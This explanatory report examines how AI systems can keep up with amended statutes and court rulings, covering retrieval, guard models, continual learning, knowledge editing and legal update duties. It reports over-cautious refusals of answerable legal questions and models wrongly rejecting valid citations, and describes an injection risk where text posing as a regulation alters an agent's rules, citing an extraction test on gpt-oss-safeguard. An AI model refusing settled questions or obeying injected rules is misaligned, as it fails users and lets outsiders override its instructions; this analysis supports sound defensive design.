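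One remedy is to train on pairs of policies, as Feng and colleagues did. Another is to tell the model that a provision has been repealed and from what date, so that the supplied text contradicts its memory. Developers also need tests that detect the problem. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for models that check images, shows the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts. It gives credit only if both verdicts are right, so a model that ignores the policy gets none.

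A model's stated reasoning is not a reliable check on whether it applied the law it looked up. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not match the policy it was asked to apply.

### Too little time to read

Some systems have very little time to read the law before they act. Li and colleagues measured how long guard models took to judge one item on a data-centre chip. The fastest took about 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about three metres. The model that reasoned at length took 8.4 seconds, in which the same car travels 116 metres.

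Developers are reducing these delays. Li and colleagues cut the time to about 0.7 seconds by training their own model to do most of its reasoning in ten internal steps instead of written sentences. It was also more accurate than the slower model on tests similar to its training data. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that first finds the applicable policy in an editable tree, with branches such as privacy, cybersecurity and legal compliance, and then judges the action under that policy. Its permission check took 1.33 seconds per task on average, compared with 4.80 for the comparison model. That is fast enough for an agent that sends emails or files forms, but not for a car passing a cyclist, which would travel 18 metres in that time.

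A car manufacturer's language model could instead read a new law once, when the legislature publishes it, and propose a new minimum passing distance for a lawyer to approve. The car would then receive the distance as a number, if its developers had trained it to accept one, and would not have to read the statute each time it acts. This works for figures and dates, but not for a rule such as "pass only when it is safe", because someone or something has to judge on the road whether passing is safe.

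OpenAI sometimes saves time by running its safety check in parallel and intervening afterwards if it finds a violation. This only works for actions that can be undone, such as publishing an unlawful post that the platform can take down a few seconds later, and not for a car's unlawful overtaking manoeuvre.

### Where the text comes from

A system that looks up the law is only as current as its source, and the source may not be official. Germany has no public, machine-readable, legally authoritative database of past versions of its statutes, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a privately run website that publishes unofficial consolidated texts with their dates. If such a site is late in adding an amendment or records a wrong date, every system that relies on it will apply the wrong rule, and retraining the model will not help.

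The U.S. House of Representatives publishes the U.S. Code in a format that marks its structure, and STARA uses those markings to split the text. For other codes, STARA's developers had to write patterns that recognise headings, definitions and cross-references. RegLab says it can add more codes where well-structured versions exist, so someone would first have to convert the ordinances of a town that publishes them only as scanned pages.

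Publication can also lag behind the law. Surani and colleagues note that new laws generally go into a supplement before editors work them into the code by subject, and that a new edition of the U.S. Code appears only every six years. A corpus built from the main edition alone could miss years of amendments. A legal assistant also needs the superseded versions, which an operator loses by overwriting the old corpus.

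Supplying the law as text also creates a security risk, because anyone who can alter the text can alter the rules the system follows. For example, an email could contain a paragraph that looks like a new regulation. Feng and colleagues guard against this by putting the policy in a trusted part of the prompt and treating everything in the record of the agent's actions as evidence, even if phrased as an instruction.

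Models don't always maintain that separation. OpenAI tested whether a user could get gpt-oss-safeguard to produce a phrase that its higher-ranking instructions forbade. The larger model withheld the phrase 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, each less often than the general-purpose model it was built from. OpenAI does not recommend these models for conversations with users, so the test does not reflect their intended use. But an agent that searches the web for the current law will find unofficial, outdated and possibly forged texts. If governments published each version of a statute with its dates and a digital signature, ordinary software could reject the forgeries before the model read them.

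## Can a model keep learning without losing the old law?

Continual learning means repeatedly updating a trained model on new material without retraining it from scratch. The developer of a legal assistant might train last month's version on this month's amendments, release the result, and do the same next month. The updates use little enough compute to run often, although each one still needs testing and approval.

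The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Because a model stores many things in the same weights, training on new examples can damage knowledge that those examples do not use. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies in which repeated fine-tuning weakened language models' reasoning, reading comprehension and ability to follow instructions.

A legal assistant that trains only on January's amendments may therefore get worse at rules that did not change. It may also lose the old rule, which it still needs for cases that arose before the change. If it has replaced "in writing" with "text form", it will wrongly tell a tenant that the objection she emailed in December 2024 was valid. A driverless car can forget last year's passing distance, but it still needs everything else it learned about cyclists.

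*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) uses the term "concept drift" for a change in the correct response to the same input. An amendment is more complicated, because the old response remains correct for facts that arose before it. The model has to learn that the answer depends on the date, which is harder than replacing one answer with another.

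### Training in date order

Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) ran an early test of continual learning on legal texts in *ChronosLex*. They trained classifiers on six datasets. For four of them, the classifiers had to sort British or EU legislation by topic, using either a short or a long list of topics. For the other two, they had to identify which articles of the Convention the applicant had invoked, or the court had found violated, in cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

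Developers usually shuffle such documents before training. Santosh and colleagues instead trained on one period at a time, oldest first, so that the classifier saw the most recent documents last. They then added methods against forgetting, of which these are the main ones:

- **Replay** stores some old documents and mixes them in with the new ones.
- **Weight protection** estimates which weights mattered most for the earlier documents and penalises changes to them.
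- **Added modules** leave the original weights alone and train a small number of new ones.

The table shows macro-F1 scores on documents from after the training period. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and weights rare and common labels equally. The last column gives the best score among five methods for reducing forgetting.

| Dataset | Shuffled | Date order | Date order, best method against forgetting |
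|---|---|---|---|
| British legislation, 18 topics | 75.0 | 78.7 | 80.6 |
| British legislation, 69 topics | 54.9 | 55.2 | 56.3 |
| EU legislation, 21 topics | 67.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| EU legislation, 127 topics | 44.2 | 45.0 | 47.4 |
| Human rights, violations found | 53.3 | 52.4 | 56.3 |
| Human rights, violations alleged | 51.9 | 50.8 | 50.6 |

Training in date order alone helped on three datasets and hurt on the other three, where the classifiers apparently adapted too closely to the latest documents. The methods for reducing forgetting raised the scores on five of the six. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, and choosing the best of five methods after the test inflates the scores in the last column. But these methods again did better in almost every case in a second test, where the classifiers were updated repeatedly and tested on the next period after each update.

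Training on old documents also helped models handle new ones. When Santosh and colleagues split the training data into an older and a newer half, models trained on the newer half did better on every dataset than those trained on the older half, but training on both halves was better still.

They did not test whether the classifiers still handled old documents correctly, because in their view "the practical need for performance over past data is limited". That is reasonable for a program that files new legislation by topic, but a legal assistant also needs to remain accurate about the old law.

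### A module for each period

Added modules seem well suited to law because a developer can keep the old ones unchanged. In *LexTempus*, Santosh and Vuong (2025) added modules to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They froze GPT-2's weights and trained one small module at a time on European court judgments in date order. When the model's next-word predictions suddenly got worse, the system treated this as a sign that the law or its language had changed, froze the current module and started a new one.

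A component called a router compares each question with the material each module was trained on. It then blends the modules into one, giving more weight to those trained on the most similar material.

LexTempus predicted new judgments much better than ordinary fine-tuning did and almost exactly as well as the best replay method. It trained less than 1% as many weights as replay and did not need to store old judgments.

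Santosh and Vuong also describe a case in which replay revived overruled law. In *Cossey v. United Kingdom* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights let states refuse legal recognition of a transgender person's gender. It abandoned that position in *Christine Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002). When both systems were asked to write the reasoning for a later case, *L. v. Lithuania*, LexTempus relied on *Goodwin*, but the replay model relied on *Cossey*. Replay prevents forgetting by training the model on old material again, and the text of an old judgment doesn't show that a later court has overruled it.

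This is only one of two examples they chose to present. The court decided *L. v. Lithuania* in 2007, so the training data may have included the judgment. In a broader test on 750 judgments from after the training period, the replay model's paragraphs were closer to the real ones than LexTempus's were.

The router has its own weakness, because it chooses modules by text similarity, not by fact date. A question about an email sent in December 2024 reads almost the same as one about an email sent in February 2025, so the router would blend the modules in nearly the same way for both.

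*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) selects models by date instead. It uses six small language models, each trained on web pages from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about a given year, the system switches off every model from a later period and combines the rest. The developer adds a new period by training another model, which leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so they lose nothing they learned.

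On about 10,000 questions whose answers vary by year, the combined system scored around three percentage points higher than ordinary models several times the size of each component. But it did worse on eight standard tests of general ability, averaging 49.6% compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the pages together, because each component had learned from only a fraction of the data.

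Switching off later models stops new law from being applied to old facts, but old law can still be applied to new facts. A question about February 2025 would still draw on every earlier model, all of which would have learned that a tenant must object in writing. Two-year periods are also coarse for legal purposes. The German rule on blood samples, for example, changed in August 2017, in the middle of one.

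### Editing a single rule

Knowledge editing changes selected weights to replace one fact. The developer states the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United Kingdom, prime minister, Rishi Sunak", and supplies a new object. One method, ROME, traces which part of the model retrieves the fact and rewrites the weights there so that the same subject and relation produce the new object.

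A good edit has to change some answers and leave others alone. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an edit that makes Sunak prime minister. It should also change the answer to "Who is married to the prime minister?" but not to "When was Sunak born?" Researchers therefore test whether the model gives the new fact both when asked directly and when the question is reworded, and whether unrelated answers stay the same.

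Legal rules are a harder test of the method than names, because a rule matters mainly through its consequences. A model that can reproduce the new section 574b is of little use to a tenant if it still treats her email as invalid.

*LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Chinese law. Annotators from law schools invented amendments to 180 articles of the Criminal Law and the Civil Code, so the new versions could not have appeared in any model's training data. For each article, they wrote a short scenario and a multiple-choice question whose answer changed with the amendment. The table shows the results for Baichuan2-13B, one of the four models tested.

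| Update method | Recites the new article exactly | Identifies the article from its text | Answers the scenario correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 50.6% | 42.2% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 76.7% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| Self-Edit | 100% | 0.6% | 46.7% |
| ROME | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| New article supplied in the prompt | 32.2% | 98.9% | 64.4% |

In Self-Edit, the model writes its own questions and answers about the amended article, then trains on them along with the text. Afterwards it could recite every amended article word for word, but its accuracy on the scenarios rose by only 4.5 percentage points. Putting the new article in the prompt added 22 points. Across all four models, the average scenario score was 37% without any update, 39% with Self-Edit and 51% with the article in the prompt.

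Even the small gain from Self-Edit is doubtful. As with the German questions, a model that applied the old law would have failed every scenario, so Baichuan2's score of 42% before any update suggests it was often guessing.

The edits also damaged the models' other abilities. After Self-Edit, Baichuan2 could hardly ever identify an article from its text, mostly because it had stopped following the instruction to name one. After ROME, three of the four models could not answer the scenarios at all. Both methods also impaired the models' knowledge of unamended articles. A third method, Knowledge Neurons, did little harm to other knowledge but taught the models very little about the amendments.

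ROME is designed for short facts, and the articles averaged more than 100 Chinese characters, so this was a hard test. *AUTOLAW* (Nguyen, Pham and Sun, 2025) reports similar trouble with a simpler task, teaching a small Llama model to recognise breaches of Singapore's regulations, such as eating on a train. Most of the ten editing methods tested made the model's answers unusable. WISE appeared to work, but probably only because the edited model answered "yes" to everything.

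Most editing methods also overwrite the old rule, so if a developer replaces "written form" with "text form", the model loses the answer for 2024. In principle, the developer could store both rules with their dates. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) concludes that a model can absorb conflicting updates only if it maintains a coherent picture of what was true at what time.

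### Newer results

The models in those tests were small and are now old, but a more recent comparison also found that updating a model's weights can damage what it had already learned. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) used real events from January 2024 to October 2025, such as changes of company chief executives. Its questions covered those events, earlier ones, and general knowledge that does not change. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, whose training data ended in December 2023.

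| Update method | Events before 2024 | Single events, 2024–2025 | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 46% |
| ROME | 11% | 3% | 45% |
| WISE | 47% | 11% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning with added modules | 35% | 71% | 40% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 11% | 80% | 45% |
| Date-aware retrieval | 50% | 92% | 51% |

Fine-tuning taught the model most of the new events, but the model lost about a quarter of its correct answers about the old ones. WISE preserved the old knowledge but taught the model almost nothing new.

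Ordinary retrieval harmed answers about earlier events even more, although it did not change the model's weights. The database held only events from 2024 and 2025, and the model evidently relied on them even when the question concerned 2014. The date-aware system prevented this by having the model recall relevant older events and arranging all the events on a timeline. A system using a legal database that keeps superseded versions, like the one Prior and colleagues used for German statutes, would not have to rely on the model's memory for older law.

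Self-distillation is the most promising recent training method. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and an expert's answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training shifts its word choices towards those the teacher would have made. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model imitates the expert's text directly, which can pull it far from its usual way of writing. The teacher's answers were about half as far from the original model's as a conventionally fine-tuned model's answers were.

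Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in turn: answering chemistry questions, choosing software tools and reasoning about medical cases. The model kept each skill while learning the next when they used self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it began to lose each skill as soon as training on the next one started. Self-distillation also did better when they taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its knowledge cutoff. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise found that a model forgets less when it trains on answers it wrote itself.

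This makes continual learning more practical for a legal assistant, because an update is less likely to damage the rest of what it has learned. But an amendment, unlike a new earthquake, replaces what came before, while the old version stays in force for earlier facts. None of these experiments tested that combination. A developer would probably have to train on pairs of questions that differ only in their dates, so that the model learns when each version applies. As of October 2026, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* still describes the available methods as trade-offs between learning new material, keeping old abilities, and using more data or computing.

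### Following a moving target

A model that learned a rule only from examples would lag behind changes in the rule, even if it forgot nothing. A short calculation shows how large the lag would be.

Suppose the learner's estimate is a distance g from the correct value. Each example closes a fraction h of the gap, leaving (1 − h)g. The correct value then moves by d, so the new gap is (1 − h)g + d. The gap stops changing when this equals g, which happens when

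g = d/h.

The learner therefore never catches up while the target keeps moving. A larger h reduces the gap, but it also makes the learner react more strongly to individual examples, some of which are misleading. If individual examples have a standard deviation of s around the correct value, the learner's estimate has a standard deviation of s√(h/(2 − h)).

Suppose a car has to learn how much room the police and courts expect it to leave a cyclist where the statute gives no figure. The expected distance grows by half a centimetre with each example, and individual examples vary around it by 20 cm. The table shows the result for different values of h. The last column shows how many examples the car would need to close 90% of the gap after a single sudden change.

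| Fraction closed per example (h) | Lasting gap | Scatter | Typical total error | Examples to close 90% of a sudden gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25.0 cm | 2.0 cm | 25.1 cm | 114 |
| 0.07 | 7.1 cm | 3.8 cm | 8.1 cm | 32 |
| 0.14 | 3.6 cm | 5.5 cm | 6.5 cm | 16 |
| 0.30 | 1.7 cm | 8.4 cm | 8.6 cm | 7 |

The slowest learner lags far behind, and noise disrupts the fastest one. Even with the best value of h here, about 0.14, the typical error is still 6.5 cm.

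An amendment usually changes a rule all at once. If each example closes a fraction h of the remaining gap between the model's behaviour and the new rule, (1 − h)^n of the original gap remains after n examples. Suppose the legislature raises the minimum distance from one metre to a metre and a half. A car with h = 0.07 closes 90% of the gap in 32 examples, but it then leaves about 1.45 metres, which is still illegal. It needs 54 examples to come within a centimetre of the new minimum, and it complies fully only if the developer adds a safety margin.

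This is a serious problem if the car learns only from penalties for its own conduct, because each example is then a violation. Most violations also go unpunished. If the police noticed one unlawful pass in a hundred, the car would have to make 3,200 unlawful passes to get 32 examples. A fleet that shares its experience learns sooner, but it commits as many violations in total. Waymo's cars received 12 citations in about seven weeks for passing stopped school buses, and at that rate a fleet would need more than four months to collect 32. In a simulator the violations would harm nobody, but a developer who programs the simulator to penalise them must already know the new rule.

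Reading the announced text avoids this limit. The statute gives the figure of a metre and a half, often months before it applies, so a system that can use the text can adjust in one step without first breaking the rule. Prior and colleagues point out that ChronosLex and LexTempus lack this advantage. Both adapt only after a new law has begun to appear in their training data, when it may already have been in force for some time.

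The text helps less with a standard such as "reasonable care", which gets much of its meaning from later decisions. It does not help with unwritten customs.

### Learning from other people's penalties

A learner could avoid many violations by watching what happens to others. For example, a new driver who sees the police stop someone for using a bus lane can learn the rule without being fined herself. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do the same.

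In their simulation, an agent enters a small community, such as the customers of a café, with errands to run. The community follows a rule that nobody tells the newcomer. It might forbid one of the exits, require people to queue in a zigzag, or reserve certain seats for people in shirts of a particular colour. The researchers made the rules arbitrary so that a model could not guess them from ordinary life. When anyone breaks the rule, a red cross visible to everyone appears over that person.

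The newcomer has 200 moves to work out the rule. It then applies its conclusion to new errands, and succeeds only if it finishes them without a violation. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 55.3% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%. Humans averaged 88% when only the best performance on each rule was counted, so an average person would score lower.

The models learned mainly from their own penalties. Their beliefs about the rule improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they saw someone else penalised, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed it had to keep its distance from people in other shirt colours. It watched others break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but changed the belief only after it was penalised itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on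 that and their own mistakes.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some of the rules and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose only from 0% to 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from other people's behaviour.

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. Most of its failures therefore came from not having worked out the rule, not from an inability to follow it. This is a strong reason to give an agent the text of a written law rather than leave it to infer the rule from penalties.

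The simulation was easier than real life in some respects, because every violation brought an immediate, visible penalty and the rule never changed during a run. The stronger models did most of their learning in the first 50 moves. After that, their beliefs barely improved, even though they kept breaking the rule and receiving penalties. If the community had changed its rule halfway through, these models would probably have been slow to detect the change.

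## How can a system keep up with court rulings?

An agent that has the full text of a statute can still break the law if a court has changed what the text means. Because the ruling doesn't change the statute's wording, a program that compares today's statutes with yesterday's will find no difference, and version-filtered retrieval will return the same provision as before. The system also has to find the judgment and link it to the provision the court reinterpreted.

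Rulings come without a notice period, so a developer cannot have the correction ready on the day of the ruling. Many rulings also apply to earlier conduct, because courts commonly treat a ruling as stating what the law always meant. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), once the Court has applied a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule in every case still open on direct review, even to events that predate the ruling.

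This complicates the use of the fact date, because a retrieval system that leaves out everything issued after that date will usually pick the right version of a statute but may also exclude the judgment that decides the case. The system needs both the old text and the newest binding interpretation of it.

### A tax that turned out to be due

The Supreme Court of India's *Mineral Area Development Authority v. Steel Authority of India* (2024) shows how far back a ruling can apply. Mining companies pay a royalty on the minerals they extract. In *India Cement* (1989), seven judges held that this royalty was a tax, and that the states therefore could not charge a levy on top of it. In *Kesoram* (2004), a smaller bench held that royalty was not a tax and that states could tax mineral rights within limits set by Parliament. The constitutional provisions they interpreted had not changed between the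 two rulings.

Suppose a mining company's compliance checker had to decide in 2010 whether such a state tax was valid. Indian courts generally follow the larger bench when two decisions conflict, and judges had relied on *India Cement* to suspend tax demands. The checker would have had good legal grounds for advising the company not to pay.

On 25 July 2024, a nine-judge bench overruled *India Cement*. The companies asked the court to apply the new ruling only to the future, arguing that the old one had stood for 35 years and that companies had relied on it when bidding for mining rights. The states replied that West Bengal had been collecting its tax since 1992, and that other states with similar laws would lose the same kind of revenue for no good reason.

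The court mostly sided with the states on 14 August. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *States’ permitted to collect retrospective tax from mine leaseholders*, the states may collect tax on transactions made after April 2005. SCC Online reports that companies can pay in instalments over 12 years from 1 April 2026 and owe no interest or penalties on demands for the period before the July judgment.

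The company in the example can therefore receive a bill for 2010. Its checker was current in 2010 because it applied the leading precedent of the time. No update could have prevented the mistake, because the court did not overrule that precedent until 25 July 2024, which is when the update lag began.

### Rulings that apply only to the future

A court can sometimes spare people this result by prospective overruling, announcing a new rule but applying it only to future situations. India's Supreme Court did so in *Golak Nath* in 1967. It held that Parliament could not amend the constitution to take away fundamental rights, but it left earlier amendments in force because the country's land reforms depended on them. In later cases the court used the doctrine to give affected institutions time to adjust.

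For a developer, a prospective ruling works like an amendment that takes effect without notice, and the old reading still governs earlier facts.

Such rulings are exceptional. The Indian court refused one in 2024 because it generally reserves them for decisions that strike down legislation, and this decision upheld the states' power to tax. In *Harper*, Justice O'Connor noted that the U.S. Supreme Court had never ruled out purely prospective decisions, but the majority's rule leaves little room for them. Britain's House of Lords overruled a 25-year-old precedent on bank security in 2005. A&L Goodbody's *Banking Case Law* (2005) explains that the judges declined to limit that ruling to the future but accepted that they might do so in another case.

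A developer should therefore assume that a new ruling also covers past conduct unless the court says otherwise. The court may take time to clarify this. In the Indian case, companies waited 20 days after the judgment to learn whether it applied to earlier years.

### Can a model recognise an overruled precedent?

Before a system can apply a new ruling, a person or a program has to notice that it displaces an old one. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested whether language models can do this, using 236 pairs of U.S. Supreme Court cases in which the majority in the later case explicitly overruled the earlier decision. In each of three tasks, the model received the full text of the later case, typically about 17,600 words long.

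In the first task, the model had to name every case that the decision overruled. In the second, it received the names of both cases and had to say whether the later one overruled the earlier one. The third task reversed the names, so the model had to say whether the earlier case overruled the later one, which is impossible. In the last two tasks, the model could also answer "unknown".

| Model | Names the overruled cases | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reversed version |
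|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

The high scores in the last column are weak evidence of legal understanding. The model only had to compare two years, and a model that answered "false" to everything would also have scored 100% there, but zero in the column before. Some of the low scores are also misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro could name the overruled cases 73% of the time, but confirmed the overruling only 42% of the time when given the name. It answered "unknown" in 131 of the 236 cases, so it was often too cautious to confirm an overruling it could apparently find by itself.

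The models did worse on older cases. GPT-5 named the overruled precedents correctly in 82% of the decisions since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those before that. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell less, from 75% to 72% to 65%. The oldest group contains only 17 pairs, so GPT-5's 35% is six correct answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and unfamiliar citation styles. The decline matters less for keeping a system current, because an editor can record the old overrulings once. More worryingly, GPT-5 failed on nearly one in five modern decisions, even though all of them explicitly overruled a precedent.

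Courts often weaken a precedent without overruling it. They may criticise it, or "distinguish" it by explaining why it does not fit the facts of the new case. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the relevant paragraphs from 239 later cases and asked how each had treated the precedent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted 79.1% of them correctly into five broad categories. It recognised 21 of the 30 cases in which the precedent was no longer valid. All the models in these two studies date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

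### Overruled cases in legal research tools

Commercial research tools have access to databases that flag overruled cases, but early versions still relied on such cases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three of these tools between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about one in three.

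Inapplicable sources contributed to 38% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Practical Law and 23% of those from Westlaw. These figures include sources from the wrong court or jurisdiction as well as overruled cases. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. Practical Law stated that the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still applied to abortion laws, although all three articles it cited discussed the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overrule *Casey*.

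Westlaw's answers sometimes included a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and then left out citations to cases with a red warning flag. If so, this safeguard removed the one clue that would have led a lawyer to the error.

Checking that the cited case is still valid is not always enough either. Lexis+ AI once took the overruled *Casey* test from a later decision that only described it. That decision was still valid and had a positive marker in the database. An overruled rule can remain in many such decisions. When India's Supreme Court overruled *India Cement*, it also overruled the later decisions that had relied on it.

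These results describe products from 2024. In October 2025, Vals AI found that both legal and general AI products could answer research questions very accurately. They differed more in how well they cited relevant and valid sources. The citation score combines relevance with validity, so it does not show how often a product relied on an overruled case.

### Watching the courts

The most direct way to keep up is to monitor new judgments. American courts issue thousands of decisions a day, and legal publishers employ teams of lawyers to record how each decision treats earlier ones in databases called citators. Even these databases are unreliable. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) describes a study by Paul Hellyer in which three leading citators all agreed on only 53 of the 357 citations that at least one of them had marked as negative.

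Language models could make this work cheaper. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes a test by the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court decisions. The models received the six sentences before and after each citation instead of the whole opinion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than 90% of the overrulings in a sample of about 1,000 Supreme Court opinions, of which 149 were overruled.

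The sample contained far more overrulings than ordinary case law does, which makes false alarms look less common than they would be in use. Another model was the only one with more than 80% of its alarms correct, so at least a fifth of Claude's were false, or about 4% of the opinions that were still good law. If one citation in a thousand recorded an overruling, the same error rate would produce about 40 false alarms for each real one. A lawyer would have to check them, but that is still much less work than reading every decision.

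Some developers avoid the problem by limiting the sources their system searches. The designers of a tool described in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) considered including all state and federal case law, but worried that the tool would return decisions no longer valid. They instead chose past briefs, internal documents and public directives, which include alerts about overturned cases. As a result, the tool cannot find a useful precedent unless one of these documents mentions it.

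Once a lawyer has confirmed a ruling, the operator can annotate the affected provision with the new interpretation, its date and the earlier conduct it covers. This avoids a training run, but the operator still needs to test whether the model follows the note instead of the interpretation it learned in training.

### Acting before the ruling

Monitoring cannot help with conduct that comes before a judgment. For that, a system would have to anticipate the ruling or avoid contested conduct.

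Courts sometimes warn publicly that the law may change. On 30 March 2011, three Indian judges noted that *India Cement* and *Kesoram* appeared to conflict and referred the question to nine judges. From then on, a compliance checker could have marked the tax as disputed, although nobody knew how the court would decide or that the decision would take thirteen years.

Predicting the outcome is much harder. In April 2007, police in Alabama arrested a car passenger, Willie Davis, for giving a false name. They handcuffed him, put him in a patrol car, searched the car and found a revolver. The search followed the binding precedent of the regional appeals court "to the letter", as the U.S. Supreme Court later wrote in *Davis v. United States* (2011). But in 2009 the Supreme Court had decided, by five votes to four in *Arizona v. Gant*, that police may search a car after such an arrest only if they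 have reason to expect evidence of the offence in it or if the person can still reach into it. Davis's case was still open, so the new rule applied to him and the search had violated his rights.

A system that had predicted *Gant* could have advised the officers not to search. But they would then have given up a search that was lawful under every binding decision in their region, and they would not have found the gun. The advice would have been unnecessary if one justice had voted differently.

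Keeping a margin is easy when one course of action is lawful under both readings. A tenant who is unsure whether an email is enough can post a signed letter. The disputed Indian tax is a harder case. Suppose a company owes $100,000 if the tax is valid and cannot get a refund if it pays and the tax turns out to be void. If late payers face a 50% penalty, waiting costs $150,000 times the chance that the court upholds the tax, so paying early is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds two-thirds. In 2024 the court ordered that no interest or penalties be charged, and under that order paying early never saves money. The assumption about refunds is realistic, because Indian courts refund a tax only to a company that proves it did not pass the cost on to its customers.

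Sometimes a system can't avoid legal risk by being cautious. If one reading of a law requires a platform to remove a post and the other forbids removing it, either choice would break the law under one of the readings.

A system can also refuse to answer or refer the question to a person. The overruling study gives a rough idea of how many referrals this would take. When asked to confirm the 236 overrulings, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and was wrong five times, while GPT-5 answered "unknown" three times and was wrong 55 times. If each "unknown" had gone to a lawyer, Gemini would have referred 128 more questions than GPT-5 and made 50 fewer errors, or about two and a half extra referrals for each error avoided. That may be acceptable for a law firm, but it would not work for a driverless car, which cannot wait for a lawyer's reply.

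Refusals also leave people without answers that the law clearly provides. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a system that is asked whether the *Casey* test still governs abortion restrictions in 2026 and refuses because the subject is controversial. The paper counts this refusal as a failure because a sound answer is available. Caution can also lead a system to reject valid law. In small tests reported in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), several models wrongly rejected good citations because the passage criticised or distinguished some other case.

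A more ambitious idea is to train models on methods of legal interpretation instead of the outcomes of past cases. Kolt and colleagues survey several, including reasoning by analogy from precedents and the standard rules for reading statutes. A model that had learned these methods well could read a new judgment and work out its consequences for cases the court did not mention. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that current systems cannot yet make the complex value judgments this requires. Developers would also have to choose between methods that can lead to different results, such as following a statute's wording and following its purpose.

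Interpreting precedent well would not have helped the officers in Alabama. In *Gant*, five of the nine justices thought the Supreme Court's earlier decision had allowed searches like theirs, but one of the five, Justice Scalia, cast the deciding vote to abandon that rule. A model that interpreted the earlier decision as those five did would have approved the officers' search.

### People learn of rulings late too

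Police officers and lawyers cannot know about future rulings either, and they may take weeks to hear of new ones, so it may seem unfair to expect more of a machine. The law makes some allowance for such ignorance. In *Davis*, the U.S. Supreme Court let prosecutors use the revolver as evidence even though the search had violated the Constitution. It reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and officers who follow binding precedent have done nothing to deter. The Indian court similarly waived interest and penalties for the years before its judgment.

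These allowances are narrower than the objection suggests. Davis's rights had still been violated, and the Indian companies still owed the tax. Both decisions also excused conduct from before the ruling, when nobody could have followed it. They do not excuse someone who keeps applying the old rule afterwards, as a stale system does.

Lawyers hear of a ruling at different times, so one who has missed it may learn of it from a colleague or an opponent. But every copy of an outdated model gives the same wrong answer, so if both sides in a dispute use it, neither may notice that the case they are arguing about is no longer good law.

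But one update can correct every copy of a model. Suppose 1,000 lawyers learn of a ruling after 30 days on average, but a few take a year. If a developer takes 56 days to update a model, as Waymo did for its cars, 1,000 copies will be wrong for longer on average than the lawyers, but none will still be wrong on day 57. If the developer takes only a day, the model will have both a shorter average delay and a shorter longest delay than the lawyers.

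Software can also record which precedent each answer relied on. The operator cannot undo advice given before a ruling, but it can use these records to find the affected users and warn them. After the Indian judgment, an operator with such records could have listed every client who had used its checker since April 2005 and been told that a state mining tax was invalid.

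## Who must keep a deployed system current, and do approval rules slow the updates?

A new law binds people from its commencement date, but few laws specify who has to update a trained system by then. California's regulations for driverless cars, which the state approved on 28 April 2026, are an exception. Under section 228.08(a)(12) of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a manufacturer that wants a permit to put driverless cars into public service must certify that the cars are designed to comply with the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances, except where safety requires otherwise. It must also certify that it will update the driving system "by the effective date of any changes" to the code or ordinances.

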